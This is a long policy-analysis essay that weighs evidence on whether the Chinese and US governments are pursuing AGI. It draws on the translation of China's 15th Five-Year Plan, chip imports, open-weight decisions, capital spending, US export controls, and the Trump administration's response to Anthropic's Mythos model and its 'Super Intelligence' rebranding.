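Both numerical targets measure use. China would meet them if nearly everyone there adopted the agents and devices available in 2025, even if AI became no more capable. A laboratory that built AGI and kept it to itself would contribute almost nothing towards them. Jamestown argues that promoting agents promotes AGI because agents are a frontier technology. Better agents may be a step towards AGI, but a target for how many people use them gives officials no reason to care whether the agents improve. Chongqing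 copied the adoption-rate target a year later.

The State Council uses much grander language around the targets. It expects AI to reshape how people live and work, bring a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces and speed up major scientific discoveries "from 0 to 1", meaning from nothing. But people said similar things about electricity, and a revolution in production doesn't require a machine as capable as a person.

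Jamestown also cites a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry and argues that AGI was part of the "operating system" of industrial strategy after that. The readout it quotes refers to 通用大模型 and 行业专用大模型, general-purpose large models and industry-specific ones. Here *tongyong* (通用, "general-purpose") describes a type of product that Chinese companies were already selling. Jamestown has effectively translated "general-purpose model" as AGI, which the next five-year plan made harder to defend.

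### One sentence of the 15th Five-Year Plan

The disputed sentence is in the plan's section on improving models and algorithms. It encourages innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, in which many agents act together, and then adds the words 探索通用人工智能发展路径. A separate sentence promotes developing general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models in parallel, and using them in high-value settings.

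Qian translates the disputed words as exploring "pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Costigan uses "development pathways toward general-purpose AI" in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). EUCLERA, an EU-funded English translation, has "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese has no word for "actively", so anyone who relies on that version will think Beijing was more eager than it was.

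If Costigan's translation is right, the government is asking for new ways to develop a kind of AI that already exists in an early form. A province could comply by supporting a model that handles text, images and speech, or an agent that does both accounting and scheduling. The wording would then mark no real change from 2017 and would not be evidence that China is pursuing AGI.

The plan calls for exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in one sentence and promoting the development of general-purpose large models in the next. That is odd if the term just means AI with many uses, because general-purpose large models are the obvious example of such AI. Qian argues from this separation that the plan treats AGI as a distinct track, and that the general-purpose translation was safe in 2017 but no longer is.

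Large models may be only one kind of general-purpose AI, alongside agents, robots and swarms, and the drafters may have wanted to support the other kinds too. Chinese plans also often repeat themselves. Costigan's translation is therefore still possible, but it is somewhat at odds with Costigan's own argument that the word "pathways" suggests a goal some years away. AGI fits that description better than general-purpose AI does.

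If Qian is right, the central government has told researchers that human-level AI is legitimate to work on, and has listed multimodal systems, agents, robots and swarms next to it, apparently as possible routes. An institute such as BIGAI could cite the sentence when applying for funding, and an official who approved the application would have some political cover. That would support the second view, at least in Qian's moderate form.

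It would still not be a plan to win a race, because the sentence contains no deadline, budget or measure of success, and its verb, *tansuo* (探索, "explore"), is tentative in this document. The drafters also want to explore a national balance sheet, offshore computing facilities and ways to count the carbon that the sea absorbs, whereas they want faster breakthroughs in the basic theory and core technology of AI. They are also cautious about very large computing clusters, which American laboratories consider essential to AGI, and propose feasibility studies for them.

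Another passage supports Qian's case. A box on frontier science commits the government, in EUCLERA's translation, to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is firmer than "explore", and there is no obvious reason for a merely multipurpose program to imitate the brain. However, the project is listed under brain science, while the box's AI entry covers chips, basic software, model design, interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers), decision-making and safety.

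AGI seems the better translation of the term in this plan, mainly because the plan mentions large models separately. The brain-inspired system also slightly supports this reading. Whichever translation is right, Beijing has promised only a small amount.

### How much the sentence changed

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The same Chinese characters were used in 2017, so this is true only if they meant something else then. AI Safety in China more carefully describes the plan's mention of AGI as the first in a major national document since 2023. It adds that the plan's phrase "exploring pathways" implies neither a near date for AGI nor confidence in any one route to it.

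The plan as a whole mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, by Martin Chorzempa's count in DigiChina's forum. He also notes its military metaphors and talk of "fierce international competition". But Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business press, calls the tone "remarkably subdued" for a country with so many leading models. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes the plan mainly as an effort to spread AI through the economy.

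The LessWrong post notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and suggests that its drafters may not have really understood what they were writing about. They may also have understood the idea and thought it didn't deserve more space.

The State Council's annual work report, from the same month, covers AI+ and support for open-source AI but doesn't mention AGI. Costigan infers that the government considers AGI important enough to include in a plan that runs to 2030, but not urgent enough to include in a one-year plan. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would probably have mentioned it in both.

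Public documents can't rule out a secret programme. Chan replies that Beijing has made no effort to hide the term AGI. Local governments put it in the titles of their policies, company founders use it constantly, and in January 2026 a research institute under the industry ministry published a report that discussed AGI openly. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that official silence about AGI is deliberate concealment, but it is less useful for ruling out a military project, which would be unlikely to appear in a city's industrial policy.

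Since the plan, Xi has talked publicly more about controlling AI than about its capabilities, as he did in Shenzhen in November. That month, *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion". The warning would be much stronger evidence of what the leadership expects if the Politburo used the phrase in a readout and ministries then began writing programmes around it.

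## What spending, chips and open models show

What a government writes about AGI may not reflect what it wants or does. In February 2026, Chan therefore suggested watching for three things that a government racing to AGI would probably do: import as many advanced chips as it could, bring the country's computing power under central control, and stop its companies from publishing their best models. Chan found that Beijing was doing none of these, and advised taking notice if that suddenly changed. By December, the evidence on chips was much the same, but the evidence on open models had become harder to interpret.

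### Imported chips

Companies use Nvidia's H200 chip to train and run advanced models. In January 2026 the US government began considering applications to sell it to China case by case, and it later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, however, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to the American commerce official Jeffrey Kessler. A Chinese government in a hurry would have let the chips in at once.

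American licensing may have caused some of the delay. It was probably not the main cause later in the year, because by then Kessler was pressing staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Beijing was rationing the chips too. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries. Each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, said that by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the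 company had sold $2.4 billion of H200-family chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and had now stopped shipping them. Kress did not explain why the company had stopped.

Those sales were less than 3% of the $89 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business had earned in the quarter before, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026). They also seem too small to account for the 600,000 chips reported to be in storage. An H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so $2.4 billion would buy roughly 100,000 of them. Other sellers may have supplied some of the stored chips, or Nvidia may not have counted them as sales yet. Even a sixth of the reported number would be enough for a 100,000-chip cluster, which nobody in China had built by early 2025.

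In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of accounts from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report that Chinese practitioners described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese companies wanted more computing power, but their government kept out better foreign chips to favour the domestic chip industry. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would be unlikely to do that.

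But Graylin and colleagues report that, despite the limit on imports, Chinese laboratories still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. A laboratory can therefore train its best model in Southeast Asia while Huawei keeps its customers in China. A government that wanted AGI but expected the contest to last fifteen years might also protect its own chipmakers, since Washington could cut off the supply of Nvidia chips at any time.

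The rationing is therefore good evidence that Beijing isn't in a hurry, but it is much less informative about whether Beijing wants AGI eventually. It would be more informative if Chinese users could no longer rent chips in foreign data centres. That became a little more likely in November, when the Commerce Department tightened its rules on these rentals. If Beijing still kept H200s out once they couldn't rent chips abroad, it would be choosing to hold its laboratories back.

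### Control of computing power

China is building a national network to link its data centres. Chan cites Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, who describes it as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered facilities. Chan saw no sign that the state was taking over Alibaba's or Tencent's data centres. According to ChinaTalk, an earlier national AI "megaproject" spread only $300 million across dozens of small research projects.

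Local politics helps to explain why China's data centres are scattered. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half, according to the USCC report. Graylin and colleagues explain that superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. A local data centre helps with several of these, even if one national cluster would train better models.

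The state did gain more say in 2026 over who gets computing power. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and central and local governments want shares in other start-ups. Some of those start-ups resist because state ownership could hurt them abroad. Graylin and Paul Triolo expect the government to help divide the scarce production capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, among Huawei and other chip designers.

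In July Huawei also showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a machine that links up to 8,192 of its chips to work as one large computer. Triolo expects its first users to be state-backed clouds, telecom operators and laboratories that need an all-Chinese system, while Moonshot and Alibaba keep training their main models on Nvidia hardware for as long as they can get it. In a centralised push for AGI, we would expect the strongest laboratories to work on the state's largest machines instead. If Beijing gave DeepSeek a big share of the country's new chips, that would be much closer to the change Chan had in mind.

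### Open and closed models

Within five months of Chan's essay, Beijing was at least considering restrictions on its best models. In July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), another Reuters report, published in The Straits Times, described meetings where the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open and unreleased ones. Officials also talked about treating the theft of AI technology as a national security offence. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had gone further and proposed barring the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restricting them to domestic use.

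The draft rules that followed in October were milder. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies but leave most AI freely exportable. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs (interfaces that let other software send requests to a model). Open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and anything already public would be exempt from the controls. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions outright bans on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

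These rules would protect state secrets while keeping most Chinese models on sale. Chinese officials could want them even if they thought AGI was decades away. They were deeply worried about Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity, and about what Washington might do with it. The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to stop the misuse of systems that can write malicious software on their own.

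In November two leading Chinese companies made opposite choices about releasing the weights of their models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Twelve days later Alibaba launched a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, and kept its weights closed, though it plans to publish the smaller Qwen4 models. Alibaba was returning to its older practice after one exception. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first model in the Max line with open weights, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) contrasts the new model with earlier Qwen flagships, which makes the decision sound like a sharp break.

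Commercial motives are enough to explain Alibaba's choice. Chinese customers pay little for AI that produces text, so laboratories increasingly depend on revenue from abroad, and anyone who can download a model can run it without paying its maker. In July, laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, and described Alibaba's more closed approach to some of its models as a business decision. But that was before Qwen4-Max, and executives might not tell foreign visitors about official pressure. Moonshot's release is better evidence, because it shows that Beijing was still allowing the release of one of the country's strongest models in November.

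This indicator has a problem even if the facts are clear. Chan expects a racing government to close its models to protect a strategic advantage, but China's models were mostly behind America's. A laboratory that is behind gives its main rivals little by publishing its models and can gain a great deal. By the USCC's count, outside developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI and also intends to stay open-weight, so at least one laboratory combines the two.

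Kristy Loke, also writing with Graylin, sees openness as a long-term commitment by China's leaders and an implicit rejection of the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference supports that reading. But China has given up fairly little to keep this commitment so far. It would be harder to keep if a Chinese laboratory built the best model in the world and Beijing had to decide whether to let everyone download it.

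### Comparing the money

In early 2025 the Believer in ChinaTalk's debate relied on two large Chinese commitments. The Bank of China had promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, and Alibaba more than 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three. The Skeptic calculated that these came to $28 billion and $17.5 billion a year, and compared the bank's figure with the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, an American project to build data centres for OpenAI.

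The bank's promise isn't really comparable with Stargate's figure, which was an ambition. The promise included loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, and it covered robots, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as computing. Company spending on buildings and equipment is a better comparison, and has more recent figures.

| Period | American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 for the US, plans from 2025 for China (ChinaTalk) | Amazon $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion, Google $52.6 billion | Alibaba about $17.5 billion a year |
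| 2025 (USCC) | Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together at least $350 billion | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime and Kingsoft Cloud together under $40 billion |
| 2026 (Brookings for the US, USCC for China) | The same four together $650 billion, as announced | Forecast to stay flat |

In 2025 the four American companies' spending was almost nine times Chinese spending. The ratio would be more than sixteen to one in 2026 if Chinese spending stayed flat, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, but that forecast is doubtful. At the same time, Bloomberg Intelligence expected the American companies to spend a little over $400 billion, far less than they later announced. Its forecast also predates Kimi K3 and the expansion plans that Chinese laboratories made in the summer.

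The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, partly because the Chinese list leaves out ByteDance and Huawei. Bank of America put China's AI capital spending in 2025 as high as $98 billion, which would cut the ratio to less than four to one, although that compares a whole country with four companies. Also, when a Chinese laboratory rents a data centre abroad to train a model, the data centre's owner records the capital spending.

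Still, the gap is very large, and it carried over into the computing used to train models. The USCC report compares two large models from 2025. The American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, and Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ to train Qwen3-Max, roughly a thirty-third as much.

Chinese companies had much less money to spend than American ones, whatever they believed about AGI, so the spending gap doesn't by itself show that Americans believe in AGI and the Chinese don't. At the start of 2026, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth about 27% as much as Nvidia, according to CSIS. Most of the money in the table is also corporate, so it is weak evidence of what the Chinese government believes.

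### Unwilling or unable

The USCC report calls it "an open question" whether China's approach comes from preference or necessity. The two are hard to distinguish because a government that doesn't care about AGI would behave much like one that badly wants it but can't get enough chips. Neither would build a giant cluster, and both would encourage efficient models, pay for domestic chip factories and deploy AI in industry.

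A made-up example shows how little some of this evidence can do. Imagine 100 governments that are unwilling to pursue AGI and another 100 that are willing but short of chips. Someone who picks one of the 200 at random has an even chance of picking an unwilling one. Now suppose that 95 of the unwilling governments have no giant cluster, and neither do 80 of the willing ones. If the chosen government has no giant cluster, the chance that it is unwilling is

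95 / (95 + 80) = 54%.

So the missing cluster, which sounds like a powerful argument, has moved the estimate by four percentage points.

Suppose next that foreign chips come on sale. Of the unwilling governments, 60 hesitate to import them, perhaps to protect local manufacturers. Only 20 of the willing ones hesitate, because they need the chips. Starting again from even odds, a government that hesitates is unwilling with a probability of

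60 / (60 + 20) = 75%.

Hesitation is stronger evidence that a government is unwilling than the lack of a cluster is, even though fewer unwilling governments hesitate than lack a cluster. An unwilling government is three times as likely as a willing one to hesitate, but only about 1.2 times as likely to lack a cluster.

All these numbers are invented, and the second result depends heavily on the 20. If willing governments can use foreign chips abroad, as Chinese laboratories do, more of them can be selective about imports. Raising the 20 to 40 lowers the answer from 75% to 60%. The example also allows only two kinds of government. Qian describes Beijing as curious about AGI but not convinced, which fits neither kind, and such a government might hesitate over imports about as often as an unwilling one.

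The useful evidence is therefore about choices that the shortage left open. Chinese capital spending, cluster sizes and the popularity of efficient models are nearly useless for this purpose, because a willing government would have produced something similar under the same shortage. The $47 billion that ChinaTalk reports for the third round of China's national chip fund is nearly useless too, since almost any large country with an electronics industry and a hostile supplier would want its own chips.

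The rationing of H200s is the best evidence so far, and it counts against a sprint. Evidence about how Beijing divides up domestic chips could be better still, because a shortage forces a government to choose who goes without. If Beijing left phone makers and city governments short so that two or three laboratories could train larger models, that would suggest a sprint, while leaving the laboratories short would be equally strong evidence against one.

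### The same test in America

Washington also shows little sign of racing to AGI by Chan's indicators. It hasn't pooled the companies' data centres. For part of 2026 it rushed approvals for H200 sales to China, its main rival, which would be odd if it believed that a lead of a few months was decisive. In June it did bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, though it later lifted the controls on Fable. Its concern was misuse by foreign military intelligence, which is similar to Beijing's concern about Mythos.

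American laboratories mostly keep their model weights closed, which the USCC report attributes to trade secrets. A company that has spent heavily on training a model doesn't want competitors to get it for free, regardless of what the company expects from AGI.

The evidence of an American race is mostly the $650 billion in spending, which comes from four companies and their investors. Brookings describes this spending as a bet on AGI. It is some evidence that executives expect AGI, but a cloud company might also build data centres to meet demand for current models, and an investor might buy shares only because other investors are buying them.

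Governments can come to depend on such a boom without sharing the belief behind it. According to CSIS, the American economy grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 when information-processing equipment and software are excluded, a category that includes much of the spending on data centres. Growth alone would have given a president good reason to keep construction going, even one with no interest in AGI.

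## What the US government believes about AGI

The claim that America pursues AGI out of conviction can be true only if someone in Washington holds that conviction. A few of Joe Biden's officials may have held it when they restricted chip exports in 2022. The people who ran AI policy for Donald Trump in 2025 openly rejected it, and their successors, who took over in 2026, have mostly been worried about hacking.

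### The chip controls of 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the best AI chips and the tools for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". The law firm Thompson Hine (2022) noted that the announcement also mentioned AI as one use of such chips, as well as China's rapid progress with supercomputers. JD Supra, a legal news site, adds nuclear weapons and human rights to the official concerns, none of which depends on AGI.

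Some officials seem to have had broader aims. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* describes how Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, who worked on technology and national security, planned the policy. For years Washington had tried to keep China a generation or two behind in semiconductors, but in September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States must now keep "as large of a lead as possible".

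A lead of two generations is enough if chips are an ordinary military supply. Wanting the largest possible lead makes more sense if a small advantage in AI could grow into a huge one, as it might under recursive self-improvement. But that goal also fits the milder belief that AI will improve many weapons and industries at once, so Sullivan's words don't show which he expected.

There is little direct evidence about AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that keeping an AGI lead was reportedly one purpose of the controls. *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, an unsigned summary of a longer article, describes a simulation that Sullivan organised in the White House Situation Room in 2022. Officials worked through ways an AI arms race with China might go, including trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI. The results are classified. If the summary is accurate, the White House considered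 AGI possible, but the simulation is little evidence of how probable anyone thought it was, because planners also rehearse events they think unlikely.

The chip controls came out several weeks before ChatGPT, so these officials weren't reacting to the excitement over it. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, later said in an interview on The Cipher Brief that "we were thinking about this before ChatGPT", and mentioned the controls immediately afterwards.

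According to The Wire China, Biden's staff knew they would have to force allies to comply and might hurt the sales of some of America's most valuable companies, but accepted this because they thought the country's lead in AI was critical to national security. This is good evidence that they sincerely thought AI was important, though that is a weaker belief than expecting AGI.

The choice of what to restrict suggests that US officials expected a long contest. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes how Washington first blocked the chips for frontier AI, then the machines and software for making chips, and then the components of those machines. Withholding chips can slow a laboratory within a year or two, but withholding components takes much longer to have an effect. Component controls would therefore have been much more useful to an official who expected AGI in the 2030s than to one who expected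 it by 2025. They would have been equally useful, however, to an official who simply wanted China's armed forces to have worse computers by the 2030s.

The administration was also divided. A Commerce official told WIRED that the White House wanted to restrict more products, while his department, which is meant to promote growth, preferred a narrower policy. Towards the end of Biden's term, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand" and called the controls "speed bumps". She evidently didn't see great value in a short delay, though someone who expects AGI soon might, because it could decide who gets there first.

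Even so, the White House continued to restrict chip sales. In December 2024, it was preparing to cap AI chip sales to countries all over the world, according to Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024). A few influential people probably acted out of fear of AGI, and the military case was probably enough for most of the others.

The clearest call for a race to AGI came from outside the executive branch. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. Sam Altman had reportedly told intelligence officials in 2017 that China already had a similar programme. The commission can only advise Congress, so its recommendation reflects its members' views and is weak evidence of American strategy.

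### Victory as market share

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed an order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The man in charge of AI policy didn't expect one country to win outright, although the word "dominance" suggests that kind of contest.

*Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes an August 2025 post on X by David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks wrote that people who feared AI had wrongly assumed that one model would start improving itself, reach AGI and leave every competitor behind. He said the best models were instead getting similar scores, and companies kept overtaking one another. He added that models still couldn't set their own objectives and needed people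 to give them context, prompt them and check their work. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". Sriram Krishnan, the other main architect of the administration's AI policy, also rejected the idea that AGI was imminent.

Sacks was right that no runaway had begun by August 2025. But companies might stay close together until one of them automated its own research, so their closeness is weak evidence about what happens afterwards.

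Sacks and Krishnan defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Chan describes some similar views among Chinese policymakers, who also mostly doubt that the winner takes all and expect AI's value to come from fitting it to particular jobs. Sacks expected many small companies to do this fitting, using general models from a few large companies. He also admired open models, which he estimated offered 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost. He pointed out that they dominated in China, and he wanted more American companies to make them.

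For about a year, the White House's stated view was close to the pragmatism that writers ascribe to Beijing. But China's AI+ initiative sets targets for how widely people in China use AI, while Sacks was more interested in how many foreigners buy it from America. Sacks could also be relaxed about AGI because American companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier AI without the government asking them to.

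Much of the administration's policy follows from this view. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with talk of a race for global dominance, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it as a call to examine and remove burdensome regulations. Also in July 2025, Trump signed an order to export America's "full technology stack", from chips to models to standards, according to the government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. In his order of December 2025, also in the Federal Register (2025), he spoke of dominance "across many domains" and took credit for encouraging AI adoption across sectors.

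The deregulation is consistent with either belief about AGI. Someone might support it because they think AGI is two years away and want to remove every obstacle for the laboratories, or because they think AGI is a fantasy but still want American companies to sell more software.

Chip exports distinguish the two beliefs better. Selling a chip to a Chinese company helps the US if winning means market share, because it keeps another developer working with American hardware, but it helps China if winning means reaching AGI first. The January 2026 decision to consider H200 sales to China therefore fits Sacks's theory and is hard to reconcile with fear of a Chinese AGI. This doesn't prove that his theory caused the decision, because Nvidia was lobbying for the same thing. The Commerce Department was also still trying to speed up approvals after Sacks had left, so the policy evidently didn't depend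 on him alone.

The Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, is the closest thing the US has to a national AI project. Trump's order, which Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* reproduces, begins by describing "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. But the mission's main purpose is to use AI in science, with 15 federal agencies, the national laboratories, universities and companies taking part. Many analysts would have classified it as AI deployment if a Chinese ministry had launched it.

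### Mythos

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave a small number of companies access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government decided the model was a national security risk. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, while the National Security Agency (NSA) used the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

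The Trump administration, which had dismissed concerns about AI safety, began to support safety checks on new models. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and the administration had later renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said in an interview that future models with such risks should be "proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Goldman 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*).

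Platformer, whose columnist discloses a fiancé at Anthropic, called this a "doomer moment". The label seems wrong if it means that officials had come to fear AGI. Goldman reports that the administration was talking much more about immediate national security risks than about existential danger. Mythos could already break into computers, so officials could fear it without holding any theory about future machines. Sacks could have been right about AGI and still underestimated a model that was excellent at hacking.

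The government doesn't seem to be spending as if it were preparing for superintelligence either. In January, before the alarm over Mythos, Congress approved up to $10 million to expand the testing centre. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, complained that the centre had less money than its equivalents abroad.

The government's treatment of Anthropic was also confused. The administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it wouldn't let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models as a result, while others were trying to get Mythos into more agencies. If officials had believed that a few months' lead in AGI would decide the century, they probably wouldn't have tried to cut off one of the country's leading laboratories over a contract. They might conceivably have done so if they thought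 the state had to control AGI completely, but they were arguing about the uses of existing models.

### Who was in charge

By June the original team had broken up. Sacks had left earlier in the year to join the president's council of science and technology advisers, and Krishnan was about to leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes the people who gained influence in their place.

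Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just imposed export controls on Anthropic. Amazon had taken its concerns about safety at Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was also worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and had found Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, receptive. Ryan Baasch, of the National Economic Council, continued Sacks's campaign to stop states from regulating AI. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough.

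These factions were fighting over who should respond to Mythos and how fast. Axios does not describe any of them as the faction that believed in AGI. This is some evidence against the view that the White House is AGI-pilled, although journalists hear more about rivalries than about officials' private forecasts.

Bessent comes closest to expressing a belief in the race. He clearly thinks losing AI to China would be a disaster, but his reasons don't depend on AGI. His warning against letting another country set the global standard for AI is about whose technology the world uses, which is how Sacks defined winning. He also sees the American lead as a defence, but a better American model would help defend banks against a Chinese hacking model even if neither country ever built AGI.

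### The June order and the controls on Anthropic

On 21 May Trump cancelled an Oval Office event because he disliked a draft order on advanced AI. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). He signed a revised version twelve days later.

Foley & Lardner's *What the New Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity Means for* (2026) describes the order as a response to concerns about Mythos and OpenAI's 5.5 Cyber model. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it the administration's biggest step yet towards federal oversight of AI. Under the order, developers may let the government examine a new frontier model before release, and agencies must strengthen their own networks and help protect critical infrastructure.

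The division of work also reflects a fear of hacking. DLA Piper's *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security are in charge, working through agencies such as the NSA. Another section of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

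According to Tech Policy Press, the May draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners, and the final order gives it up to 30. Both versions make the scheme voluntary and rule out compulsory licensing, so even the draft had dropped Hassett's comparison with medicines. An extra 60 days would matter in a race that months could decide, and also to any company with a product to sell. It is unclear from Trump's objection which concern he had in mind.

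The government soon imposed compulsory controls alongside the voluntary scheme. Later in June, Lutnick's export controls led Anthropic to take down Fable and Mythos. Axios described the result as in effect a licensing regime that might come to cover other laboratories. The controls fit the fear that foreigners would use the models for hacking. They fit a race to AGI less well, since American customers lost access too, although Anthropic could presumably keep developing the models in private.

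### "Super Intelligence"

The way Trump chose the name "Super Intelligence" suggests that it does not reflect a new belief in AGI, even though his administration began using it within months of its first serious alarm about AI. In *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Trump first tried the name in a speech at the United Nations in September, where he complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior". "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation.

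Trump signed the order on 29 September, after a White House meeting with technology executives, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. A week earlier, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) had described the plan as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. The legal definition of "Super Intelligence" is the one Trump used for "artificial intelligence" in his order of January 2025. The official reasons, which Giella quotes, are about what today's systems can already do for science and medicine, and they include no forecast of a machine that surpasses people at everything.

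Officials also applied the name to the past. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), which tracks the change, reports that the White House fact sheet for the order refers to the Biden administration's "SI policies". At the start of October, the government's AI website used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By the end of the month, the site was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI".

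The new site says that "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. It then explains that whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and security rewards, which is how Sacks defines victory. The line about superintelligence is therefore weaker evidence for the first view than it seems when quoted alone.

Trump's own remarks also need careful reading. In a television interview on 8 November he said that Xi Jinping is "all in to SI, as I call it". Trump uses "SI" to mean AI, so he was claiming only that Xi is fully committed to AI, which nobody disputes. In the same interview he accepted guardrails so long as they don't leave America "in a deep second position". On 4 December he said the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care. This at least hints at worry about what AI could become, though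 a single offhand remark is weak evidence.

### The accord and the "Super Intelligence Force"

The accord that Trump signed with technology companies on the day of the order is harder to dismiss as branding. Six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance welcomed it as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them.

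On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). According to Inside the Suits, the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office will help lead it, along with the official in charge of research at the Pentagon. In early December, the Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

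Audits cost companies money and may expose information they want to keep private, so officials who demand them probably have a real concern. It could be hacking, systems that escape their operators' control, or declining public support for AI. The audit criteria would be better evidence of their concern than the Force's name. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that national security was the top priority.

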